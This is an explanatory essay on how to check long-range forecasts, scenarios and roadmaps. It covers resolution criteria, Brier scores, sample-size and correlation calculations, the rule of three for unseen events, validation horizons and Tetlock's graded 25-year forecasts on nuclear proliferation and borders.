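# Validating Long-Range Forecasts and Roadmaps: Outcome Checks and the Documents That Stand In for Them

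## What can be checked in a forecast, a scenario or a roadmap

Documents about the distant future differ in what their authors commit to. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, best given with a date and a probability, such as a 30% chance that a fusion plant will feed a national grid by 2045. A *scenario* describes a path into the future that its authors present as possible or likely, often without a probability. A *roadmap* lists goals and target dates that an organisation sets for itself. A *recommended plan*, such as the AI governance plan AI 2040, is a scenario of what should happen, and its results depend on whether anyone adopts it.

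Forecasts, scenarios and roadmaps are not sharply distinct. In the 1960s Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve, now known as Moore's law. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the curve predicted the industry's progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into a formal roadmap. Chip makers presumably then worked to stay on the curve, so its later accuracy was partly their own doing and is weaker evidence of foresight.

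An *outcome check* compares a document's predictions with what happened. This is easy for next month's weather but impossible for a forecast about 2050 until that year arrives. Until then, a reader can at best ask how the same method has performed before, and over what stretch of time. The *validation horizon* of a method is the longest lead time at which enough of its forecasts have been compared with outcomes to judge them. It can be much shorter than the lead time of the questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts political and economic questions with horizons of up to 25 years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. The accuracy he reported as "long-term" mostly concerned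 forecasts of three to five years.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether it came true. *Resolution criteria* are the written rule and the data source used to make that decision. For example, a forecaster might give the chance in January that each of four countries will pass an AI law by 31 December. A law would count if the country's official gazette had printed it by that date.

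| Country | Stated probability | Outcome (1 = passed) | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The *Brier score* is the average of the last column, here 0.125. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The score means little until it is compared with a *baseline*, a simple forecast that a good forecaster ought to beat. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and being certain that nothing would change would have scored 0.50. The forecaster beat both, but with only four questions, that could easily be luck.

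Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by stating *q*. If the gap were not squared, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to state 100%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a *proper* scoring rule.

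*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About seven in ten of the events a forecaster called 70% likely should occur. Good calibration is necessary but easy to achieve, since, as Muehlhauser observes, anyone can do it by predicting fair coin flips at 50%.

### Splitting a document into claims

The first step of any check is to split the document into single claims and sort them by what could count against each. These checks don't work on a whole document, because an eighty-page scenario is neither true nor false, and a reader who tries to grade it all at once will end up grading its tone. The example below splits up an invented paragraph from the roadmap of an AI testing institute.

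| Claim | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2028 we will employ 200 testers." | Dated and observable | A staff count below 200 on that day |
| "Developers will come to submit every major model to us." | Observable but undated | Nothing, on any particular day |
| "If they do, serious accidents will become rarer." | Conditional | Developers submit every model, and accidents do not become rarer |
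| "Accidents fell last year because of voluntary testing." | Causal | An equal fall among developers who did no testing |
| "Governments should make testing compulsory." | Recommendation | No event; only objections to its aims or to the factual claims beneath it |

Outcome checks rely on dated, observable claims, which some authors list separately from the start. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) copied the tables and added a column for updates, leaving the original post unedited, including its typos. Open Philanthropy (2017) judged a list of 100 technology predictions to be perhaps the easiest part to evaluate in *The Year 2000*, the 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that helped to found futurology.

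Two cautions apply even to this easy kind. A single miss does not refute a forecast that gave a probability of 70%, since three in ten such forecasts should miss. Testing such probabilities takes many forecasts. And a dated goal in a roadmap is partly under its author's control. If the institute hires 200 testers, it has kept its word, but that does not test the belief, contained in the conditional claim further down, that 200 testers make AI safer.

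An undated claim can come true, but no one can show that it has failed, because its author can always reply that the day has not come. The only remedy is to ask the author for a deadline, and a refusal to name one is informative.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, class both scenarios and plans as conditional predictions. A scenario is a prediction that certain results will follow if its conditions hold, and a plan is a prediction that whoever carries it out will reach the goal. Their example of a scenario is that mass unemployment will follow once there is an AI that is as capable as a person, cheap to run and can be copied at will. Until someone builds such an AI, unemployment figures cannot count against this claim. Much of a long scenario may consist of claims like this, which remain untested if their condition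 never arises, and a grader who marks them "wrong" for that reason has made a mistake.

Causal claims are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. People may agree on an outcome and still disagree about what caused it. Trend lines often rest on an unstated causal claim. For example, the economist Robin Hanson used the intervals between past upheavals, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next would come. Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea by imagining a slightly different history. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution could plausibly have come later and the pattern would have looked different, which suggests that the dates depend more on accidents than the model allows. Because this is an argument rather than an observation, it can only shift confidence in the model.

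To check a recommendation, the checker has to find the factual claim behind it. "Governments should make testing compulsory" presumably rests on the conditional belief that testing, if made compulsory, would prevent accidents at a tolerable cost. Armstrong and colleagues do the same with philosophical arguments. John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, but this conclusion doesn't rule out any observable behaviour by a machine. Armstrong and colleagues extract the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs. They warn against using the method to exaggerate an opponent's claim or tone down a friend's, and they accept that the original author may disown the result. A careful checker therefore keeps the original sentence next to the extracted one.

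### Why past long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser looked for systematic evaluations of how forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead had turned out, and then commissioned one. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and to find which methods, time frames and subjects were associated with accuracy. Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little of value from any of these evaluations, and gave seven reasons.

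The first obstacle to checking a forecast is vague wording. Some old forecasts are precise enough to judge, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are too vague. A 1964 forecast said, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," but nobody can say what accuracy counts as reliable. Another from 1964 promised a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily, so this forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

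Even a precisely worded forecast cannot be checked if the data are missing. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Over decades, agencies stop collecting some series and change the definitions of others, which forecasters cannot prevent.

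Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words such as "possibly", which readers interpret very differently. If half of someone's predictions come true, her Brier score depends on how confident she said she was. It is 0.25 if she gave each prediction a 50% chance, and a worse 0.41 if she gave each one 90%.

A fourth obstacle is the lack of a baseline. A forecaster can score well by making easy predictions, such as that world population in ten years will exceed five billion. Tetlock gave every question a complete list of mutually exclusive answers, so he knew that a random guess would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a third of the time when the options were "expand, contract or stay the same". Long-range exercises rarely allow such a comparison, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess model that Mullins used.

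The remaining obstacles concern how people ran the exercises. Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked them. Forecasters seldom competed on the same questions. Even where one method did better than another, almost no study had the randomised design that would show why. It is also hard to know whether results from one setting apply in another. Tetlock chose his questions with great care, while Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly while deciding on grants and rarely had a base rate to start from.

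Muehlhauser concluded that the record he had was not enough to settle whether long-range forecasting works. Later gradings, including more of Tetlock's own data, have added to that record. Anyone writing a new document can remove four of the obstacles at the time of writing by specifying the wording, the data source, the probability and the baseline. Removing the others requires someone to organise a study.

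### Rewriting a vague sentence

Wording a forecast so that it can be checked is harder than it looks. Two strangers could disagree about nearly every word of a familiar kind of forecast, such as "By 2030, leading AI companies will face serious independent oversight." "By 2030" may mean the start or the end of the year, "leading" doesn't specify which companies count, and "serious" depends on the reader's judgment.

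A first repair might read: "By 31 December 2030, the law will require independent testing of advanced AI models before release." There is now a date, and testing is something one can observe. But whose law? Does an act count once the legislature has passed it, or only when its duties apply? Is a tester independent if the developer pays the bill? Under this wording a rule about medical devices that contain AI might count, which is hardly what the author meant. A second repair:

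> On 31 December 2030, a US federal statute will be in force that bars developers from releasing some general-purpose AI models to the public until an organisation they neither own nor control has tested each model and sent the government a written report.

The resolution criteria then settle foreseeable disputes. "In force" means that the duty to test already applies on that date and that no court has suspended it nationwide. "General-purpose" excludes rules for a single use, such as medicine or aviation. State laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements do not count. A tester can qualify even if the developer pays it. The forecast is checked against the official published text of US federal law, and a panel of three people, named in advance, settles any remaining doubt by majority vote. Muehlhauser notes that human judges could resolve almost any imprecise forecast, but that this would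 often be prohibitively expensive, so it is better to leave the panel little to decide.

The author can test the wording before publishing it by giving it to two people who have not discussed it, along with some invented cases. Both should answer no if Congress passes an act in November 2030 whose testing duty starts in 2032, and yes if a court has suspended the duty in only one state. If their answers differ, the criteria need another line. The author then adds a probability, perhaps 15%, and a baseline, which can be "no change in the law from the day of the forecast".

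A precise forecast can miss the broader concern behind it. The statute might require only a perfunctory test, and the forecast would then come true without serious oversight. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a good forecasting target should be unambiguous and give decision-makers a useful signal, and they admit that such targets are very difficult to create. Forecasters usually address this by writing several narrow questions about one broad concern. Here, they could add a question on whether any regulator has blocked a release.

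### What a panel of AI forecasters thought feasible

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked specialists what research on AI forecasting should come first. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then give ratings. Of the 32 people invited, 15 took part, and 12 of them rated the proposed research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

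It would be easy to come away with the impression that the panel thought validation important but hopeless. The scores are more interesting than that. "How effective can long term forecasting of AI progress be?" scored 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility of any question. How best to validate forecasts of AI progress, a separate question, scored 4.62 for importance, the highest of all, and 3.84 for feasibility, against an average of 3.35. (In their main text the researchers call it the most feasible question as well, but their own table gives that place to the aggregation and reporting of metrics, at 4.31.)

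Only eight or nine people rated each question, and the researchers suspect that practitioners were over-represented, so small differences in the ratings are not meaningful. But the 1.7-point gap in feasibility is not small, given standard deviations below 1. A likely explanation is that the validation question named two methods, "historical data/near-term progress", that don't require waiting decades. The researchers wrote that it was an open question whether near-term progress can be used to validate longer-range forecasts. The panel may have rated how easy such a check is to carry out, not whether it would validate a long-range forecast.

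### Whether a forecast can ever be validated

An older and more radical doubt would remain however much the wording or data improved. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a computer model of a natural system. They had in mind groundwater and climate models that governments were basing decisions on, but added that the same was no doubt true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

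The paper's argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, every relevant element is given. An open system always contains things the modeller has left out or only estimated. The paper gives the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. She had meant what she said, so her statement was incomplete rather than false, but the failed prediction alone could not show which. Likewise, when a model's prediction fails, either the main idea or one of the many supporting assumptions may be wrong.

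A successful prediction is no easier to interpret than a failed one, because it does not prove that the model is right. Inferring that it does is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. If someone stays home to work whenever it rains, finding them at home working does not prove that it is raining. Several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel out. A model that matches the past well may still fail to match the future, since small errors grow with time and conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that were in effect outcome checks, in which hydrologists went back to see how models had performed and found that none had predicted the future accurately.

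The logic is sound, but as Oreskes and colleagues say themselves, it also means that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. It applies equally to tomorrow's weather forecast and a scenario for 2050. If the two deserve different degrees of trust, the difference must come from how well each has been confirmed. Oreskes and colleagues write that "confirmation is a matter of degree," and that the more numerous and varied a model's successful predictions are, the more probable it is that the thinking behind it is sound. A weather forecaster has made thousands of successful predictions, while a scenario's author may have made none.

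Rykiel (1996) built on this concession in *Testing ecological models*, replying that to validate a model is to show that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, which is possible without claiming that the model is true. The modeller must specify the purpose, criteria and context beforehand, and must test again if the context changes. Rykiel quotes the ecologist C. S. Holling, for whom provisionally accepting a model takes only "a sufficient degree of belief to justify further action". The dispute is partly about the word "validation", since Rykiel agrees that the theory inside a model is only ever accepted provisionally. But Oreskes and colleagues had already objected that "adequate for a given purpose" leaves open who decides what is adequate. That objection still holds, because an organisation that writes its own criteria can write easy ones.

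Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further and doubts that observations should be taken to confirm a model at all, since modellers usually know from the outset that it is false in places. People who treat a good fit as support for the whole model will trust its other results without warrant. They should instead test whether particular users, working in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve a particular purpose with it. A storm-surge model may be adequate for predicting dangerous water levels over the next 48 hours, in today's climate, when trained forecasters use it, but this doesn't show that it is adequate for other uses. By the same standard, a forecaster's success with elections six months away is evidence of how well she predicts elections at that range, and someone who wants to rely on her for 2050 needs a further argument.

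Anyone can find some flaws in a model without waiting for outcomes. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, calls for many different tests and full documentation, and rejects validation in the sense of establishing truth. He examined an early version of DICE, William Nordhaus's influential model of climate and the economy, and found that 36% of carbon emissions disappeared from it, which violates the conservation of matter. Correcting this error increased the warming produced by a given amount of emissions, which weakened Nordhaus's case for low carbon taxes. A model deserves some belief if it passes such tests, perhaps enough for a cheap and reversible decision, but an expensive or irreversible one calls for a record of forecasts checked against outcomes at a similar lead time.

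## How many outcomes a test needs and how long they take to arrive

Before grading a record of forecasts, a checker can calculate whether its outcomes are enough to distinguish between rival forecasts. This depends on how many outcomes there are, how far apart the forecasts are and how strongly the outcomes are correlated. The outcomes of long-range forecasts are usually not enough, but the calculation takes only an afternoon, while grading may take months.

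### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose Ann and Bob answer the same yes-or-no questions about events that happen 10% of the time. Ann says 10% every time and Bob says 20%. The *likelihood ratio* compares their forecasts by dividing the probability Ann gave to what happened by the probability Bob gave to it. When an event happens, the ratio is 0.1/0.2, which halves the odds that Ann is the better forecaster. When it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, which raises those odds by an eighth.

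Ratios from independent questions multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, −0.693 for an event and +0.118 for a non-event. Since events happen one time in ten, Ann's average gain per question is

0.1 × (−0.693) + 0.9 × 0.118 ≈ 0.037.

If a checker starts with no preference and wants odds of 20 to 1, the total must reach ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by the average gain of 0.0367 per question gives about 82 questions. Statisticians call this average gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that it is also the rate at which a gambler who knows the true chances can grow her bank against a bookmaker who has them wrong. If Bob took bets at his own odds, Ann's money would grow by a little under 4% per question.

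Even 82 questions may not be enough, because Ann can be right and still be unlucky. If eight of the 82 events happen, the odds are 24 to 1 in her favour. If twelve happen, the odds slightly favour Bob, and even when Ann is right, twelve or more will happen about one time in nine. The checker needs roughly 260 questions to have a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1 in her favour.

The number varies a great deal with the forecasts under comparison. In each row below, Ann states the true rate.

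| Ann says | Bob says | Average gain per question | Questions for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.037 | 82 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 147 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.003 | 960 |

Simulations and real contests give numbers of the same order. MacKay considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on events with a true chance of 50%. Judged by the Brier score, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated longer versions of a real contest. It found that the actual winner, if their forecasts were exactly right, would need about 576 matches, or nine World Cups of 64 matches, for a 95% chance of winning. The contestant who came third would need about 1,024. David Aldous's *A Prediction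 Tournament Paradox* (2019) also concludes from simulations that 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy.

MacKay offers a rule that can be used without knowing the true chances. If two forecasters typically differ by *d* on each of *N* independent questions, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores is at most *d*/√*N*. With typical differences of 0.1 and 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a gap below about 0.02 could easily be luck. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 and concludes that he had probably been lucky.

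*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that 100 questions revealed even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. The author argued that being consistently off by ten points still matters, in reply to a reader who suggested that if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, the difference between them is too small to matter. The author's argument seems right, because an insurer who charges for a 10% risk when the true risk is 20% will go bankrupt even if the error is hard to detect.

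### Correlated outcomes

All of this assumes independent questions, and questions about the future of one technology or one government are seldom independent. If *n* outcomes each have variance *v*, and each pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent outcomes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information:

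*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 82 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of questions is 82/9.1, or about 9. Ann's expected advantage over Bob then falls from 20:1 to about 1.4:1. Writing more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 10 at that correlation.

Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects helps. Medical and educational researchers face the same problem when they study patients from one practice or students from one class. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* multiplies the sample that independent students would require by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of students in a group and *r* is the correlation within a group. Suppose a checker has ten questions on each subject, with a correlation of 0.1 within a subject and none between subjects. The multiplier is 1.9, so about 156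 questions on 16 subjects would give as much information as 82 independent ones.

A checker will rarely know *r*, but can try several values. In educational research, most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.05, the 82 questions count as about 16 independent ones, and at 0.20, as about 5. If the conclusion is the same across that range, the exact value doesn't matter.

When comparing two forecasters, the correlation that matters is between their score differences on different questions, which may be smaller than the correlation between the events. Suppose that Bob expects faster AI progress than Ann on every question. A general slowdown would then make him look worse on all of them. If he expects faster progress than she does on half the questions and slower progress on the rest, the slowdown hurts him on some and helps him on others, and the record is more informative.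 So a checker should look at which way the forecasts differ on each question before counting the questions.

A hidden common cause can also make a test misleading, however many questions it includes. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes events that all have the same chance of happening, either 25% or 75%, but nobody knows which in advance. The best forecast for each event is 50%. Yet someone who says 25% throughout, or 75% throughout, will look better whenever that guess is right. Because the result depends on a single underlying event, whether the shared chance is 25% or 75%, testing a thousand events would only make the lucky guesser look more impressive.

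Frongillo and colleagues also prove how many events are enough for their own contest rules to pick a nearly best forecaster with high probability. That number grows with the square of *b*, the maximum number of events that any one event can depend on strongly, counting itself. For events in groups of five, it is 25 times the number for independent events. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real contests may need far fewer events. For instance, if the events within each group of five always turn out alike, a contest needs only five times as many events as it would if they were independent.

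### Overlapping periods

A checker could test a forecasting method on historical data instead of waiting for new outcomes, but 150 years of annual figures contain only six separate 25-year periods. Starting a 25-year test in every possible year would give 126 overlapping tests. Neighbouring tests would share 24 of their 25 years, and a single war or boom could show up in 25 of them.

Six outcomes provide little evidence about which of two forecasters is better. If Ann gives each event a 10% chance and Bob gives it 20%, the expected odds between them after six outcomes are only about 1.2 to 1. Even a forecaster who is correctly 90% sure each time would need about eight outcomes to beat someone who always says 50% by odds of 20 to 1. If each outcome takes 25 years and they arrive one after another, that is 200 years.

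Stock market researchers have studied this problem closely because they often try to predict returns over several years from a short history. One case simulated in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) has 300 months of data, which contain only five separate five-year periods. To the researchers' surprise, using every overlapping period made the estimate of a predictor's power up to 20% more biased than using only the separate periods. They had concluded in *Long-Horizon Predictability* (2019) that overlapping periods add only a marginal benefit, and that the usual statistical corrections for the overlap had left the evidence looking much stronger than it was.

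New forecasts avoid the shortage of history, but they again require waiting for outcomes. A group that writes 20 independent questions a year, each with a 25-year lead time, will see its first outcomes in year 25 and pass 82 outcomes in year 29. This estimate is optimistic because questions written in successive years about the same quarter-century will be correlated, for the reason just given.

### Events that have not happened

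Some long-range documents are about disasters that have never occurred. A record with no events still limits how probable the event can be. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest *p* consistent with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*.

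This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in a series of keyhole operations. They gave the rule for *n* above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below about 3%.

If an AI developer has released 60 models without a serious accident, the risk per release could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the next 60 releases would be about 95%, but the same record is also compatible with no risk at all.

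O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the rule's assumptions as two possible outcomes, independent trials and a constant probability. The last two may not hold here, so the rule may understate the risk. Models from one developer may share the same flaw, and the risk per release may rise because later models can usually do more than earlier ones. In other respects the rule is too pessimistic. People easily mistake its upper limit for an estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. If two complications have each occurred in none of 100 operations, adding their limits gives 6%, although the data support a limit of about 3% for the two risks together.

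Rival forecasts of a rare disaster are even harder to separate than the rule of three suggests. In a 2022 tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among "superforecasters" (generalists with good records on short-range questions) and 3% among AI experts. Suppose that humanity reaches 2030 safely. If the risk is constant over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, each estimate implies a probability of surviving the first eight:

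- at 0.38%, 0.9962^(8/78) = 0.9996
- at 3%, 0.97^(8/78) = 0.9969

The ratio is about 1.003. Someone who in 2022 thought the two estimates were equally likely to be right should in 2030 give the lower one a probability of 50.07%.

The evidence is stronger if the risk is concentrated in a few early years. Suppose all of the experts' 3% fell before 2030, because they thought the first powerful systems would be the dangerous ones, while the lower risk was still spread evenly. Reaching 2030 safely would then favour the lower estimate by 0.9996/0.97, or about 1.03. That is more than ten times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale, but still very little. The timing matters more for what the experts should forecast next. If all the risk was early, they should put the remaining risk at zero in 2030, whereas at constant risk about 2.7% would remain. If they had instead placed the danger in the 2040s,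 we would learn nothing about their estimate from reaching 2030 safely.

Whatever dates are chosen, survival can favour the lower estimate by a factor of at most 1/0.97, or 1.031, which is the factor for 3% against no risk at all. For survival alone to produce odds of 20 to 1, the higher estimate of extinction risk by the chosen date would have to be 95% or more. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to record it. Choosing between 0.38% and 3% therefore requires evidence other than survival.

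### When the world or the method changes

Suppose a checker does find enough 25-year forecasts, made in 1990 and due in 2015, and they did well. This tests the method for 2025 to 2050 only if the process that produces the outcomes remains similar in the relevant ways. Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, expect trend curves to dominate forecasts thirty years ahead, and say that the trends will certainly break at unknown points. Even a modest break can cause a large error over such a period. If annual growth rises from 2% to 3% just after the forecast is made, the true level after 25 years will be 28% above the forecast.

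Deciding whether the same process operates in the old and new periods requires a judgement about causes, which more data from the old period can't supply. A curve that predicted research output well while people did all the research may fail once machines do much of it. A forecast of the number of retired people in 2050 is more reliable, because most of them are already adults and death rates change slowly.

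The need for more outcomes conflicts with the need for relevant ones. A checker who needs more separate 25-year periods has to go further back, to decades that resemble the coming ones less. Six such periods cover the past 150 years, and some of them come from before electricity was widespread. Dropping those makes the sample more relevant but too small to use.

Methods also change. A forecasting team that adopts a new procedure this year will wait 25 years for its first 25-year outcome, and will probably have replaced the procedure long before then. AI forecasting systems are replaced even faster, perhaps within a year or two. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would keep making long-range forecasts so that it might eventually learn whether they work, at least in its own case. But the forecasts that come due in ten years will test the training and methods of the staff who made them,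 and their successors will still need some reason to think that they forecast in the same way.

Backtesting, which means running a current method on questions that have already been resolved, avoids the wait, but whoever chooses the questions already knows how things turned out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that has since shut down. Later news reports rarely mention it, so people who generate questions from those reports will seldom ask about it, although a forecaster at the time could have faced many questions about it.

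Grading forecasts before their deadlines causes a related problem. In 2030, a grader can mark the question "Will this happen by 2040?" only if the answer is already yes. If the grader sets aside the unresolved questions and scores the rest, a forecaster who always says yes will get a perfect score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends using only questions for which the grader could by now have confirmed any possible answer. The same restriction applies when people grade a scenario or a list of predictions halfway through. They should wait until 2040 to grade a prediction with a 2040 deadline, even if it has come true early.

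### Stating a validation horizon

Weather forecasters publish something close to a validation horizon. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* defines the European weather centre ECMWF's forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which its forecasts stop being better than the historical spread of weather. A conference presentation of the same name puts this at 16 to 23 days for the weather at one place and moment, and much longer for averages over larger areas and longer times. According to *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, meteorologists generally don't report forecasts beyond such a limit, except in experimental work, while economists have had little agreed information about where their own limit lies.

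Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned the idea into a formal test. They compare forecasts one period ahead with the long-run average, then forecasts two periods ahead, and so on, until the forecasts are no longer detectably better. The limit is the last lead time that passed, which for economic growth was on average only two quarters. With long-range forecasts, the procedure can also stop because there are no more outcomes to check. A checker should report that case separately, because an untested forecast calls for a different response from one that was tested and found useless.

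A version for long-range forecasts might go as follows.

1. Name the method, the kind of question and the baseline, and decide how small a difference in accuracy would change the decision at hand.
2. Calculate how many independent outcomes it would take to detect that difference.
3. For each lead time, count the questions whose deadline has passed, using separate periods only, and reduce the count for correlation.
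4. Find the longest lead time at which the reduced count is still large enough, with no shorter lead time falling below it. This is the validation horizon. Then report whether the method beat the baseline there.
5. Give the years that the outcomes come from, and say what must stay the same for them to be relevant.

For example, a hypothetical forecasting group wants to detect a difference as large as Ann and Bob's, which takes 82 independent outcomes. Its questions come in groups of ten on one subject, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, so it divides each count of outcomes by 2.8 to get the equivalent number of independent outcomes.

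| Lead time | Questions past their deadline | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 600 | 214 |
| 3 years | 240 | 86 |
| 10 years | 30 | 11 |
| 25 years | 0 | 0 |

The group's validation horizon is three years. If its report contains a forecast for 2050, it should state the three-year horizon next to the forecast and give the group's reasons for expecting a method tested at three years to work at 25.

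## What graded long-range forecasts have shown

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, grades the 25-year forecasts from Tetlock's study of expert judgement, the last of which came due in 2022. It is probably the best evidence on probability forecasts over such a period, although the long-range questions were a small part of the original project and few people expected forecasters to show any skill 25 years ahead.

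### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 20 countries, and any terrorist or similar group, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the declaration with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a nearly identical list of candidates. They also judged 40 possible border changes, whether by secession, force or negotiation. Based on how the forecasters described their own work, only four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and only nine of the 34 as experts on borders.

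Tetlock chose questions about things that change slowly, because nobody can predict something like who will be US president in 25 years. He also picked cases where change was at least imaginable, since anyone could have predicted that Iceland would not build a nuclear bomb. Over 25 years, the event in question happened for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

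The study compares the forecasters with two baselines. The "no change" baseline gives every event a probability of zero, so its Brier score is the share of events that happened. The other baseline gives every event a probability equal to the frequency that the researchers later observed. It is harder to beat because it uses a frequency that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Average Brier score | Experts | Non-experts | "No change" | Observed frequency |
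|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear status, the experts averaged 0.034 over all three lead times and the non-experts 0.057. The experts were better at distinguishing the countries that went on to test weapons from the rest. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave the two groups average probabilities of 72% and 9%, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts were also wrong less often when they gave a probability above 50% (23% of the time, against 45% for non-experts). One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves and that North Korea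 was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Expertise made no detectable difference in forecasts about borders. Experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, and both groups beat the baselines. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics that breaks up a state. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

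Error also grew faster for border forecasts, by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 for forecasts of nuclear status. The researchers extended curves fitted to these scores and projected that border forecasters would do no better than a coin toss after a little over 50 years, while proliferation experts would still beat one after 100. These projections are guesses based on three lead times, and the forecasts have still been checked against outcomes only up to 25 years ahead.

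### How much the result depends on chance and on coding

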